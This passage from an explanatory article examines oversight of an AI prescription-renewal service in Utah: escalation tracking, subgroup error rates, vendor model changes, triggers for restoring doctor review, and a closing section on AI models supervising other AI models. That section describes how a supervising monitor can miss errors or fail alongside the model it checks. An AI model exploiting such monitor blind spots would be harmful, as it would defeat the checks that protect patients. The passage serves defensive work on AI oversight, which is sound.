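
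A change in the escalation rate is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. A fall might mean that patients are sending clearer photographs, that engineers have loosened a rule, or that the interviewing model's questions no longer cover painkillers. The hospital should track each reason for escalation separately. If escalations for interacting drugs fall from 40 a month to 5 while the number of apixaban patients stays the same, someone should read the conversations that week.

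Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of 950 patients who speak fluent English get a wrong renewal, compared with 6% of 50 patients who don't. The overall rate is 1.25%, only slightly worse than 1%. A 10% sample would include about five of the 50 patients, too few to detect the difference. Reviewing all 50 would be better, although finding no errors would still be compatible with a risk of up to 5.8%. Utah plans to collect data on effects in specific patient populations in later phases. The state has already heard multilingual support described as a benefit, so it should measure accuracy by language in the first stage, while doctors still review every case.

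Harm that builds up over repeated renewals needs a separate analysis. The hospital should compare patients at their first, fourth and eighth renewals and measure the share with an overdue creatinine result, an out-of-date weight or a dose that is no longer right for them. Otherwise, a stable error rate per renewal could hide a growing group of patients who receive the wrong dose every time. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. These prescriptions are often for other medicines, so they don't show what happens to one prescription over time. A patient who joined in January and received 90-day supplies could have had only three or four renewals of the same drug by October.

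### Changes to the model

Evidence from the first 250 patients applies to the version of the system that treated them. Mello's warning about scope creep, reported by TechTarget, also covers vendors that change a tool after its adoption. In its plan, Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes into training and update clinical guidelines regularly. The signed agreement doesn't require the company to resume human review before prescriptions are issued after such a change, however large.

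A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA for changes it intends to make to a device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan as part of its decision on the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. As of July 2026, Doctronic had no FDA authorisation and therefore no such plan.

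A hospital can use the same format in its contract with a vendor. For the model that reads pill bottles, the plan might allow the vendor to train it on photographs from new phones, as long as the updated model misreads 2.5 mg as 5 mg in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test photographs. A change from renewing prescriptions to starting new ones would fall outside the plan and need a new safety case. The contract should also forbid the vendor from replacing the underlying language model without notice, even if the vendor considers the new one better.

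Before release, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 stored renewals. If the two versions disagree on 150, doctors can review those 150 closely and a small sample of the rest. This works well for a dose rule, which always receives the same facts, but less well for a model that interviews patients, because a new version might ask questions that the stored conversations don't answer. For that model, the hospital needs to test the new version on simulated patients, then have doctors review its renewals before they are issued for a period.

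### When to restore review

The hospital should decide before launch what will trigger a return to review by doctors, because people under pressure to keep a service running can easily find reasons to delay it. The triggers below are examples.

| Event | Immediate response | When the hospital can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| The log links a serious injury to a wrong renewal | Review before issue for that drug | The cause is known and the correction has passed its tests |
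| Doctors find one wrong dose of a blood thinner in a sample | Review before issue for all blood thinners | A search of the log has found every similar case |
| The vendor installs a new interviewing model | Review before issue for every drug | 300 patients have had no dangerous error, which rules out a rate above about 1% |
| The connection to the laboratory fails | A doctor decides every renewal that needs a blood result | The connection works and the missing results have arrived |
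| Escalations fall by a third without a planned change | Review of every renewal on the day of issue | Someone has explained the fall |

The injury trigger depends on the log because some patients will bleed even if the system makes no errors. At 1.5 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, a service with 1,000 apixaban patients would expect about 15 a year, and restoring full review after each one would keep it in place most of the time. An investigator should examine every major bleed within a day and restore full review if the log shows a wrong dose, a missing fact or a check that didn't run.

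Restoring full review also requires enough doctors. At six minutes per case, reviewing 10,000 renewals a month takes 1,000 hours, while reviewing a 10% sample takes 100. A hospital that has kept only enough staff for the sample can't quickly return to full review, so shutting down the system without a backup plan would leave patients without their tablets. The hospital could limit the service to as many patients as its doctors could take back, or arrange reserve staff in advance. If neither is enough, the doctors should review blood thinner renewals first and issue short supplies of safer medicines while they work through the queue.

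### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

Software could check every case much more cheaply than doctors could. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already requires a language model to review all patient interactions for quality and safety. The monitoring system must also look for answers that depart from medical guidelines, warn of possible medication errors and send urgent cases to a physician.

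Suppose 20 of 10,000 renewals are wrong, and the supervising model flags 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It raises 517 alerts, of which 18 are for wrong renewals. Doctors would find most of the alerts needless and might start dismissing them. On these figures, the supervising model is still well worth having, because doctors who examined each alert properly would find up to 18 errors in 517 cases, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two.

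The 90% figure is the weak point because some errors are harder to detect than others. The supervisor can detect that the system ignored the woman's mention of Advil, but no second model can detect facts that never reached the conversation, such as a rise in her creatinine since March. If 15 of the 20 errors came from such missing facts, the supervisor would catch at most five. Two models from the same developer may also be wrong about a drug in the same way, and an update that changes both could make errors rise while alerts fall.

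The hospital should keep a random sample of cases the supervising model passed and have doctors review them with access to the patient's full record. It should also plant errors of several kinds, including questions the interviewing model never asked, and report the detection rate for each kind. If the supervisor detects 98% of ignored drug interactions but none of the missing questions, a fixed questionnaire will help more than a better supervisor.

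The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) has launched a programme called ADVOCATE to build agentic AI for managing cardiovascular disease, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. Cardiovascular care is a demanding test of automated supervision because treatment can involve changing doses and combining several drugs, not just continuing an old prescription. A convincing trial would compare automated supervision with review by doctors on the same patients, include planted errors, and follow the patients long enough to show whether either kind of supervision prevents strokes and bleeds.
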